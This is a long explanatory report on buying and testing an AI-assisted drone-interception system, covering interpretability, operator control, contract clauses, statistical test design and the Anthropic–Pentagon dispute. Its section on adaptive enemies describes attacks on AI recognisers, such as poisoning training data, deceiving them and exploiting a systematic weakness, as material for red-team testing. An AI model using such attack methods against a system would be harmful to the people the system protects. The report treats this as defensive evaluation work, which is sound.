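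Rudin adds that readability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team made larger gains when it could read a model, spot faults in the data and correct them. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reports a similar experience in credit scoring, where readable models beat black boxes, possibly because they were easier to troubleshoot.

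Rudin also offers a theoretical reason. Many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well. If that group is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. This makes it worth looking for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular task.

Other evidence suggests that readable models perform modestly worse than black boxes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a black box with a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The black box had a 0.917 chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, and the readable model had a 0.900 chance. *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests that the gap may be wider for data with very many dimensions or subtle patterns, which would include camera images.

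Readable models can also take more work to build. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that matching a black box's accuracy with a readable model takes substantial expert knowledge, so the buyer gives up specialists' time instead of accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that one method of building smaller, clearer decision trees took up to a hundred times as much computing time as the ordinary method. Rudin accepts that readable models take extra effort but thinks a flawed decision in a high-stakes case would be worse. A defence programme could often fund the extra work.

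For the invented system, the answer probably differs between sensors. Rudin's case is strongest for radar, which supplies quantities such as speed, height and size. The camera supplies pixels, and for images Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with examples from their training, such as the head of a particular bird. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from, but they were tested on ordinary photographs. A drone two kilometres away may fill only a few pixels and have no visible parts to compare.

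Rudin's reply to the worry that people will game a readable model does not apply in war. A person who raises their credit score by paying off debts becomes a better borrower, but an enemy who makes a drone fly like a bird only evades the recogniser.

*Improving Explanations* (2026) still calls the general dispute contentious, partly because there is no agreed measure of readability, but a buyer doesn't need to settle it. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The invented programme could ask every bidder for that comparison, using the base's own radar tracks and pictures. Bidders have little reason to try hard with a model they don't want to sell, so the programme should also pay an independent team to build a readable one.

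### Whether automation and control conflict

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that more automation need not mean less operator authority. Older scales of automation run from full human control to full automation, so any increase in automation appears to reduce human control. Shneiderman treats the two as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim high on both. A surgical robot, for example, can automate fine movements and so let the surgeon make more precise cuts.

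The swarm commanders at Fort Campbell fit this description, because automatic allocation let one person direct far more robots than anyone could steer by hand. But Shneiderman's chart is a guide for designers. It has no units on either axis and can't be used to prove that a given system achieves both. Shneiderman also accepts that some tasks leave no time for human intervention, and his examples include defensive weapons, airbags and pacemakers.

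Operator authority conflicts with performance when the operator needs time to decide that the system also needs to respond. In the hypothetical system, barring launches over the village or closing the zone gives the commander more control without slowing any launch. Requiring approval for each launch, however, takes time that the interceptor may need. Designers should therefore look first for forms of control that people can exercise before an attack.

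*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which develops Shneiderman's framework, calls high human control with little automation "over-control" and treats it as a risk alongside over-automation. Steering every interceptor by hand would be an example of over-control.

### When delay costs lives

Supporters of faster systems argue that waiting for a person also kills people. In the queue example, at four alerts a minute and 12 seconds per review, launching unless the operator refuses leaves 22 fewer drones unopposed than requiring approval, but leads to 2.4 more launches at friendly aircraft. The faster rule therefore does less harm overall if a launch at a friendly aircraft does less than about nine times the harm of an unopposed drone.

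A buyer should take this argument seriously, because if the drones carry explosives and barracks stand beside the fence, a slow approval process may lead to more deaths than it prevents. The same reasoning underlies Hegseth's instruction to record delay as a "risk of inaction" and the 2026 American strategy of fielding AI faster.

One reply is that the comparison covers only harm. A commander who could feasibly have checked whether an aircraft was civilian cannot excuse failing to check by pointing to the drones stopped that night. The trade study therefore deals with the law before it totals anything.

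The programme can also gain time in other ways. If the intruder flies at 20 metres a second, a radar that detects it one kilometre further out gives the operator another 50 seconds, twice the original allowance. A faster interceptor would also help. A supplier who says that approval takes too long should have to price these alternatives. They will not always work, because a drone may stay hidden behind a hill until it is 1.2 kilometres away, 60 seconds from the fence. Classification takes 10 of those seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 40. The remaining 10 are less than an average review takes, so the interceptor must launch automatically or it will not launch in time.

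Speed also has drawbacks that a count of launches does not show. An interceptor sent after a bird is not available for the next drone, and an attacker can use cheap decoys to empty the launch boxes. It is also unclear how well people decide under time pressure, and the National Academies list its effect on decisions made with different kinds of AI among the questions that still need research.

Delay in buying the system needs a separate answer from delay in using it, because the base may have no defence at all while a programme spends another year on trials. A programme can usually field part of the system before the rest is ready. The hypothetical programme could first field the version that requires approval, for use against single intruders, and allow automatic launches only after trials of that mode. Shneiderman asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring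 in systems that act too fast for people to intervene. Since nobody can correct such a system during an attack, the need for speed in combat is also a reason to take more time over testing.

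## Writing requirements that a supplier can be held to

A threshold in a trade study binds a supplier only if the contract states it in terms a tester can check. If the contract for the invented base-defence system requires only that it "shall be explainable", the buyer has no grounds for rejecting a console that gives explanations operators can't use.

### From interviews to requirements

The MITRE guide by McDermott and colleagues is meant to help developers write more specific requirements. Its starting point is that plenty of research exists on how people work with automation, but designers of operational systems rarely use it. The guide turns that research into general requirements under ten themes:

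- observability: what the machine shows of its current activity
- predictability: what it shows of its future activity
- directing attention: alerting people to what matters
- exploring the solution space: generating and comparing courses of action
- adaptability: coping with the unexpected
- directability: people's power to redirect the machine
- calibrated trust
- common ground: shared beliefs, assumptions and intentions
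- information presentation
- design process: the methods the developers use.

The themes are too general to work as contract clauses. Predictability requires a projection of "what the future situation will be if current trajectories are continued", but with no minimum time horizon. Directability means that people can "stop processes, change course, toggle between levels of autonomy" or take manual control, but it sets no time limit for the machine's response. Developers using the guide are therefore expected to tailor the general requirements by interviewing experienced people, analysing the notes and then writing specific requirements.

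McDermott and colleagues recommend at least three to five interviews for each role, so that one person's experience does not skew the result. In the invented programme, that might mean 12 to 20 interviews with operators, commanders, maintainers and helicopter pilots. Each lasts about 90 minutes. The first half hour covers the envisioned system, the person's job and the automation they already use, and the remaining hour covers what they would need from the new machine. Experts often talk in generalities, so the interviewer asks them to describe a particular occasion.

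Analysts then code the notes by labelling each remark with its theme. Suppose an operator recalls that a photographer's drone was once over the runway and nobody had told the console crew. The analysts could label this "common ground", because the crew and the guardroom had different ideas of what was in the air. The tailored requirement might be that the console shows every friendly drone within five seconds of it being added to the flight schedule. An interdependence analysis would help the team check that it has covered every such exchange.

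A dozen interviews can reveal a need, but not how often it arises or how fast the system must respond. The programme has to get those figures from the geometry of an attack and simulator trials. The guide is also written for human factors specialists, whom a British programme should already have because of JSP 912.

### Three clauses rewritten

The system in these clauses is invented, and the figures are illustrative. A "trained operator" is someone the buyer picks at random from those who have passed the supplier's course.

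**Weak clause: "The system shall be explainable."**

> When the system proposes a launch at a single object, a trained operator shall, within 12 seconds, name the main evidence for the system's label for that object and decide correctly whether to approve. Operators shall succeed in at least 90 of 100 simulated cases. The label shall be wrong in 40 of the 100 cases, and operators shall refuse the launch in at least 34 of these. The buyer shall choose the cases from recordings that the supplier has not seen.

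The number of wrong labels matters. If only 10 of the 100 labels were wrong, operators who approved every launch would make 90 correct decisions without checking anything. Investigators need a separate clause, which might require that the buyer's engineers can reproduce any label from the log within one working day.

**Weak clause: "The system shall behave predictably."**

> The tester shall pause a simulated engagement. Within ten seconds, a trained operator shall state whether an interceptor will launch in the next 20 seconds, which object it will pursue and what it will do if its radio link fails. All three answers shall be right in at least 90 of 100 engagements. The 100 shall include 30 massed attacks. No interceptor shall leave the permitted zone during 200 flights in winds of up to 15 metres a second.

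The first part tests whether people can foresee the system's behaviour, and the second tests whether it keeps to its limits. A system that left the zone in 1.5 per cent of flights would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 200 flights, so the buyer should also require evidence that engineers have verified the monitor.

**Weak clause: "The system shall keep a human in the loop."**

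> No interceptor shall launch without the operator's approval unless the commander has authorised automatic launches. In simulated attacks with an average of two alerts a minute, arriving at random, trained operators shall decide on at least 90 per cent of alerts within 30 seconds. They shall refuse at least 95 per cent of launches proposed against friendly aircraft. A stop command sent at least three seconds before impact shall prevent the impact in at least 99 of 100 flights.

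According to the earlier queue calculation, one operator who averages 12 seconds per review would decide only 78 per cent of these alerts in time, so a design with a single such operator would fail. A bidder could pass by making reviews shorter or more uniform, or by proposing a second operator. The clause leaves that choice open because it specifies a result. A clause such as "shall display a heat map" is easier to check, but a supplier could comply with it without helping anyone decide.

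A requirement that sets a success rate also needs to state the number of attempts. Suppose the contract requires success in 18 of 20 independent attempts. A system with a true success rate of 80 per cent would pass about 21 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 95 per cent would fail about 8 per cent of the time. Requiring 90 successes in 100 attempts reduces each of these error rates to about 1 per cent, which protects both the buyer and the supplier.

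Suppliers may reasonably object to being held responsible for how the buyer's soldiers perform, since a good console could fail a test if the operators had not finished their training. The contract should therefore specify who selects and trains the operators, and it could allow one retest with new ones. The buyer also has to replace test cases once suppliers have seen them, or suppliers may tune later versions to pass.

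Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that in October 2026 the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on buying AI in support of presidential directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Like "explainable", these terms are hard to test until someone defines the task and the pass mark.

### Access, changes and replacement

The contract has to give the buyer access to the software and help from the supplier, because the buyer cannot run these tests, or repeat them after an update, without both. The terms for the invented system might be as follows.

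| What the buyer needs | Why | Illustrative term |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | To test it with altered inputs and rerun it after an accident | A working copy of every delivered version on the buyer's own computers |
| Data | To find gaps in the training and allow another firm to retrain | A description of the training data, and full rights in everything recorded at the base |
| Logs | To investigate without depending on the supplier | Complete logs in a documented format |
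| Notice of changes | To retest before operators meet new behaviour | 60 days' notice, no installation without written acceptance, and a right to go back to the old version |
| Test support | To repeat trials throughout the system's life | A simulator and 30 days of engineers' time a year at a fixed price |
| Replacement | To change the recogniser without buying new radars and interceptors | A documented interface open to other firms, and six months' help with the handover |

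Ownership of a trained network can be hard to settle. Under American defence procurement rules, the government normally gets unlimited rights in software developed entirely at its expense, but it takes commercial software under the supplier's usual licence. A recogniser may start as a commercial product and then be retrained with public money on the base's recordings. The contract should therefore specify rights separately for the network's learned settings, the training pictures and the labels people have added to those pictures.

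A supplier may refuse to hand over the learned settings because a competitor could copy them. It could instead leave a copy with a third party, who would release it to the buyer if the supplier went bankrupt or withdrew. The buyer should ask for prices on all these rights while several bidders are still competing, since it will have much less bargaining power after signing. It should also connect a second firm's recogniser during the trials, because a right to replace software is of little use if nobody knows whether the replacement will work.

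### Australia's contract plan and Athena AI

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proposes making the supplier's ethical and legal work part of what it must deliver. The report, which does not represent an official Australian position, describes a 2019 workshop in Canberra with 104 people from 45 organisations. Participants posted hypotheses about military AI on an online platform, with evidence for and against them. The organisers sorted the results into 20 topics under five headings: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability.

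The method has three tools. A checklist guides developers, and a risk matrix records each ethical risk and its proposed treatment. For larger programmes whose assessed risk exceeds a threshold, the contractor also writes a Legal, Ethical and Assurance Program Plan. A contract document called a data item description specifies what the plan must contain.

If the plan is a deliverable, the buyer can reject an inadequate one, which it cannot do with a general promise to behave ethically. A supplier can still build a poor machine after writing an excellent plan, so the invented programme would need the plan to show how the supplier intends to meet the three clauses and the tests to show whether it has met them.

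Athena AI is an Australian system that helps soldiers recognise objects they must not attack, such as hospitals. In a 2022 article, Tara Roberson, Stephen Bornstein and colleagues described how the government-funded project built in ethical and legal considerations during development. Bornstein led the company behind Athena AI, and the article is a reflection on the project that does not measure how many wrongful attacks the system would prevent. A contract for such a system should set a maximum rate of missed hospitals, because a soldier may take the absence of a warning as permission to fire.

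### Finished products and fast purchases

A buyer of a finished commercial product has less influence over the design. The console already exists, the training data may belong to other customers, and the supplier may want to send the same update to everyone. A small military order may not justify a separate version. Buyers also have trouble learning from each other's contract terms. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept had to sue for records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

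Fast acquisition routes leave less time for negotiation. The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon created to bring in commercial technology, often uses "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most procurement rules. The parties can negotiate data rights freely, but the standard clauses that protect the buyer do not apply automatically. A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a second competition. Any right left out of the prototype agreement is then harder to obtain, because the supplier no longer faces competition.

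The unit's *Responsible AI Guidelines in Practice*, published in 2021, adapt ethical review to this pace. They give officials and companies questions for planning, development and deployment. During planning, for example, the team asks whether it has defined the task, a measure of performance and a baseline. It also asks who owns the data, who is responsible for the mission, what harm the system could do and how users would return to an earlier version if it failed. The guidelines set no pass marks, so each programme still has to write its own clauses. The questions are most useful for finding missing terms quickly.

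If a product is already finished, the invented programme could test it against the three clauses before buying it. A product that passed with single intruders but failed in massed attacks might still be worth buying for use against single intruders, provided that the contract and the base's orders excluded its use in massed attacks. Even in an urgent purchase, the buyer should insist on complete logs, control over updates and a way to leave the contract, because agreeing those terms takes far less time than building a new console.

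### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier may also want to limit what the buyer does with its product. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

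On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon formally designated it a risk in early March, under two laws.

The Pentagon argues that a supplier must not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, its research chief, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during a conflict. He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. In a later declaration, he added that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time for any exception to its limits. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that a supplier creates operational uncertainty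 if it reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. It also presented evidence that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

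On 27 August the district court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It set aside the designation under one law but accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, which defines the risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinions. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at subversion and deception, and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces limits on use.

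On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. The government was expected to appeal the August ruling (Axios, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The exclusion that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

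Buyers can draw practical conclusions before the final judgment. The Pentagon is right that nobody can run an operation by asking a supplier for permission. The operator of the invented system has 50 seconds to deal with a single intruder, and a call to the supplier could take that long. Any limit on use therefore has to be settled before the system enters service. The appeals court's point about new versions is a reason to require notice, testing and written acceptance for each one.

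The disputed terms were also vague. It is unclear whether "lethal autonomous warfare" would include the hypothetical interceptors, which launch automatically at drones but could kill a helicopter crew by mistake. "Any lawful use" settles who decides, but not whether the product works for every such use. If a supplier thinks its model is too unreliable for a task, the buyer should ask for the test results behind that view. The contract could then list the conditions in which the supplier has demonstrated the model's performance, and require the government to accept the risk in writing before using the model outside them. This would not satisfy a supplier that objects on principle, so the buyer needs to learn of any such objections before building a system around the product.

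The dispute also shows why the right to replace software matters. In March the Pentagon gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. In late October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, though some of the reports of difficulty it cites date from March. If the invented programme lost its recogniser in the same way and had no tested substitute, its operator would have to identify every object by eye until a replacement was ready.

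## Testing whether operators can understand, foresee and stop the system

Test and evaluation is the set of trials and analysis a buyer uses to decide whether a system meets its requirements. American programmes divide it into two kinds. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions, and testers who do not work for the supplier judge the results. The contract clauses for the invented base-defence system need both kinds of testing.

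### American test guidance

In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published guidance on testing human systems integration in AI-enabled systems. It recommends combining observed behaviour, surveys and interviews to measure concepts such as usability, workload, trust and situation awareness.

Each method makes up for a weakness in the others. Suppose operators in a trial of the invented system approve 98 per cent of proposed launches and say in a survey that they trust the recogniser. The console's log shows that they opened the camera picture for only one object in five, and in interviews they explain that the picture takes four seconds to load. Testers who relied on the survey alone could mistake the trial for a success, because they would not know that operators rarely opened the picture, or why.

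The guidance also warns against "golden crews", operators so skilled or well prepared that their results do not represent ordinary users. The two commanders in the DARPA swarm trials, who had spent four years developing the system, are an example. Testing with a golden crew can show how well a system performs at its best, but the base will staff its console with whoever is on the roster. The contract already requires the buyer to pick test operators at random. The invented programme should also test some of them at the end of a night shift and keep the supplier's engineers out of the room.

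Newer documents appear to have added to this guidance without replacing it. The most important is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024 and is binding on operational testing. It leaves the AI office responsible for issuing methods and best practices. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how. Two guidebooks on developmental testing followed in 2025. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas to test early, to avoid costly rework. A programme should still ask the AI office which version of its guidance is current.

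The manual covers all three properties. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it normally performs well. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. But the manual sets no pass marks, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that the department's measures of human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature", so each programme has to choose and defend its own measures.

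The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI. It would apply to the invented recogniser, which learned from labelled pictures, but not to a steering network trained by trial and error in a simulator or a language model that wrote explanations for the console. If a supplier added either of these, the programme would have to test it without a procedure from the manual.

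### A test plan

The invented programme could organise its testing as follows.

1. State each claim with its users, conditions and pass mark, using the contract's clauses.
2. Set aside test cases that the supplier will never see.
3. Test the recogniser alone, then with the console and operators, then with interceptors in flight.
4. Run a separate operator test for each of the three properties, in quiet periods and in massed attacks.
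5. Let mock attackers look for weaknesses.
6. Give the results, including the failures, to the lawyers and to the person who will accept the remaining risk.
7. Repeat the relevant tests after every update.

For the second step, the Department of Defense manual says developers and testers may share one set of test data, but it also requires an independent set that developers never see and that has no cases in common with the other sets. The independent set must include unfamiliar examples as well as typical ones. The programme appoints a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data. For the invented system, the independent set might contain recordings of a drone model that came on the market after the supplier finished training.

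The third step needs both real and simulated trials, because testers cannot safely send an interceptor at a real helicopter to see whether the operator stops it. Live trials use real people and equipment, virtual trials put real people in simulators, and constructive trials simulate the people too. The invented programme could measure braking distance in live flights and operators' decisions in a simulator. It would also need some trials that combine the two, because a simulator may leave out the glare, noise and radio delays that make the real job harder.

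### Asking operators what happens next

In the contract's predictability test, testers pause a simulated engagement, ask the operator what the system will do next, then resume the simulation and compare the answer with what the system does. The test resembles Mica Endsley's method for measuring situation awareness, in which the simulation freezes at random moments, the screens go blank and the operator answers questions about what was happening.

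Testers can blank the screens to find out whether an operator already knows what the system will do next, or leave them on to find out whether the operator can work it out from the display. The invented programme should do both, because an operator who needs eight seconds to find the answer on the screen can cope with a single intruder but not with five.

A raw score can flatter the system. Suppose a launch follows in 80 of 100 pauses. An operator who always answers "it will launch" gets 80 per cent of those questions right without understanding anything. Testers can correct for this by calculating

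skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the score from always giving the commonest answer. An operator with 90 per cent accuracy then has a skill of (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5, halfway between that simple guess and perfect prediction.

When operators predict badly, the testers need to know whether the cause is poor training or an unpredictable system. They can restart the simulation 20 times from the same pause, with small changes in wind and sensor noise. If the hypothetical interceptor chases the left-hand drone 12 times and the right-hand one eight times, nobody could predict its choice with more than 60 per cent accuracy, and more training would not help. If it chases the left-hand drone all 20 times and operators still guess wrong, better training or a clearer display may help.

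Many of the pauses should come when something has gone wrong, for example when ice has covered a camera or an interceptor has lost its link. Testers should also ask operators how sure they are, because operators who know they can't predict an interceptor's actions will probably keep watching it, while those who are confident and wrong may look away.

### Planting errors

Explanations are useful to an operator if they help the operator reject wrong outputs without rejecting right ones. Testers check this by showing operators a mixture of correct and incorrect labels, with explanations, and recording which ones they reject. A second group, chosen in the same way, sees the same labels without the explanations, so that testers can tell whether the explanations made a difference.

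The planted errors should be mistakes that the recogniser has actually made, because its explanation of a real mistake may support the wrong label. If testers instead take a correctly labelled helicopter and change the word on the screen to "drone", the console's explanation will still describe a helicopter. Operators will spot the mismatch, and the test will make the explanations look better than they are.

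Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study radar operators and similar observers, separates two reasons why an operator might reject more errors. Sensitivity is how well the operator can tell wrong labels from right ones. Bias is how ready the operator is to reject a label at all. If H is the share of wrong labels that operators reject and F the share of right labels that they reject, then

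sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that operators cannot tell right from wrong. A positive c means that they are reluctant to reject labels, and a negative c means that they reject them readily.

Suppose the invented programme compares two explanation displays with a console that shows only the label.

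| Console | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Explanation A | 80% | 25% | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Explanation B | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |

Explanation A raises the share of errors caught from 60 to 80 per cent, as a supplier could truthfully advertise, but only by making operators more suspicious. They are no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and a warning before the shift might have had the same effect. Explanation B does improve their judgment. By the same calculation, the fullest display in the vehicle experiment by Mercado and colleagues raised d′ from about 0.8 to 2.1, so participants were judging the advice better and not just rejecting it more often.

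A change in bias can still be useful. If launching at a helicopter is much worse than missing a drone, the commander may want operators to be suspicious. But the commander can change bias by giving orders, while improving sensitivity requires better information or training.

The contract's test, in which 40 labels in 100 are wrong, measures sensitivity efficiently but makes operators unrealistically alert, because they meet an error every few minutes and keep looking for the next one. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a target object. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. The invented programme should therefore add some long, dull shifts with one or two errors in them. These shifts produce little data per hour but resemble the real job much more closely.

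### Timing the stop

To test operator authority, testers give the operator a reason to stop an interceptor and measure the time from when this cue appears until the interceptor has stopped and is no longer a danger. Measuring only until the operator presses the button leaves out the radio delay and the braking, while measuring from when the operator first looks at the right part of the screen leaves out the time taken to notice the cue, which is the hardest part.

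Tests also have to vary the cue for the operator to stop the system. A flashing alarm tests only whether the operator can press a button quickly. Operators will take longer to respond when a helicopter appears at the edge of the camera picture without an alarm, because they have to be paying attention to notice it. A supplier who reports only response times to alarms has left out the harder test.

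An average stopping time can hide failures. Suppose testers run 200 simulated stops in which the cue appears 7.5 seconds before impact. In 180 trials the interceptor stops after six seconds, in 14 it would need 11 seconds, and in six the operator never notices the cue. The average for the 194 trials in which the operator reacted is 6.4 seconds, which is within the limit, but 20 of the 200 interceptors hit something they should not have. The test report should state that one stop in ten failed, and it must count the six operators who never reacted. Software that calculates an average reaction time will often drop those six trials because they have no reaction time.

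Testers also need enough trials to see the slow cases. It takes 59 independent trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the slowest 5 per cent of cases, and 299 trials to have the same chance of seeing one of the slowest 1 per cent.

Interviewing the operators about every slow case is worthwhile because these cases often have a common cause. In the invented trial, operators might say they hesitated because stopping one interceptor meant choosing it from a list of five with similar numbers. A button that stops all five would be quicker, but it would also abandon the good interceptions. Testers should therefore count unnecessary stops too, since an operator who halts everything at the first doubt will record excellent stopping times but leave the base undefended.

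### How many trials are enough

Suppose the invented system completes 300 independent trials without a single failure. Its true failure rate could still be close to 1 per cent. If the system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would give a perfect run only 5 per cent of the time:

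(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or 0.99 per cent

If a system completes n trials without failing, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 / n. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 trials with no failures, or about 475 with one.

The trade study for the invented programme allowed three launches at friendly aircraft per 10,000 friendly flights. By the same rule, showing directly that the system meets this limit would take about 10,000 friendly flights without such a launch, or five years at the base's 2,000 friendly flights a year. The programme therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as thousands of recorded tracks, the operator trials and a formal check of the rule that blocks launches at friendly signals. The result then depends on assumptions, for example that the recordings resemble next year's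 traffic, and the test report should list them.

Trials are independent only if the result of one does not help predict the result of another. Fifteen trials with the same operator are not independent, because a careless operator will probably be careless in all of them. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of trials per operator and r measures how alike one operator's results are. With an assumed r of 0.1, three ways of running 300 trials without a failure give different results.

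| Operators | Trials each | Equivalent independent trials | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 15 | 125 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 30 | 77 | 3.8% |

Running more trials with the same operators is usually cheaper than recruiting new ones, but the buyer learns more by adding operators. The same is true of testing more machines and testing on more days. For example, three hundred flights in one calm week in June are weak evidence of how the system will perform in November.

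### Enemies who adapt

The arithmetic holds only if future engagements resemble the trials. That assumption is reasonable for weather, but less so for an enemy, who looks for the recogniser's weaknesses.

Suppose that drones flying in one unusual way always deceive the invented recogniser, and that one ordinary drone in 500 flies that way. In trials with ordinary drones, the failure rate is 0.2 per cent, and the chance that the weakness never appears in 300 trials is 0.998³⁰⁰, or 55 per cent. These figures are correct for ordinary drones, but they stop applying once an attacker discovers the weakness and flies every drone that way. The failure rate is then 100 per cent.

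Mock attackers can search for such weaknesses. The Department of Defense manual requires trials of techniques aimed specifically at AI, including poisoning its training data, deceiving it and extracting information from it. These trials are harder to generalise from than ordinary ones because the attackers learn from each attempt, so the attempts are not independent. The result also depends on the attackers' skill, time and knowledge of the system. If one team fails to get a drone through in three nights, a better team might succeed in one, and a real enemy may have a captured interceptor to study.

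An attacker's success is therefore much better evidence than a failure. One drone that gets through by a repeatable method proves that the weakness exists, however many earlier attempts the system defeated. The test report should give the attackers' budget, their access to the system and the time they needed for their first success, rather than a percentage of attacks stopped. For the invented system, "two engineers with commercial drones and no inside knowledge found a way through on the second night" is more useful to the commander than "the system stopped 97 per cent of attacks".

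Testers playing the attacker should also target the operator. They might send harmless drones every hour until the operator stops checking, or time an attack for when a helicopter is returning. A test of the recogniser alone would not reveal either problem.

### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine, when they study, develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined the protocol, and although the United States has not, the Pentagon's own policy requires a legal review. The protocol does not prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their findings, and only a minority of states are known to review weapons regularly.

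The lawyers ask, among other things, whether troops can direct the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects. They can answer largely from the design if the weapon is a rifle, but for a learned recogniser they depend on test results, so the testers should ask them early what evidence they will need. The lawyers reviewing the invented system would want to know how often it launches at friendly or civilian aircraft, in which conditions, and how often the operator can stop it in time, none of which they could learn from an overall accuracy figure.

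The lawyers might approve the weapon with conditions, such as allowing automatic launches inside a closed zone but not over a public road. Those conditions would then have to appear in the commander's orders and, where possible, in the software's limits. Even after the weapon is approved, the commander still has to judge at the time whether a particular attack is lawful.

Updates complicate the legal review. In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review weapons again after modifying them. A full review of every retrained recogniser would overwhelm the lawyers, but without any further review a weapon could change into something they never approved. The invented programme could agree in advance which updates need a full review. The lawyers would receive a short report on an update that made the recogniser slightly better at identifying the same kinds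 of drone. They would fully review one that added a new class of target, such as the people who launch the drones.

### Cuts to the American test office

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in service or in testing. The office oversees the armed services' trials and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that the law did not require and to cut its staff. He estimated that this would save more than $300 million a year.

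GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) is an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress. The authorised civilian posts it lists for the Pentagon's weapons testing office add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, cites a starting figure of 126 from the same audit (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) likewise reported a cut of nearly 100 posts. The testing office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

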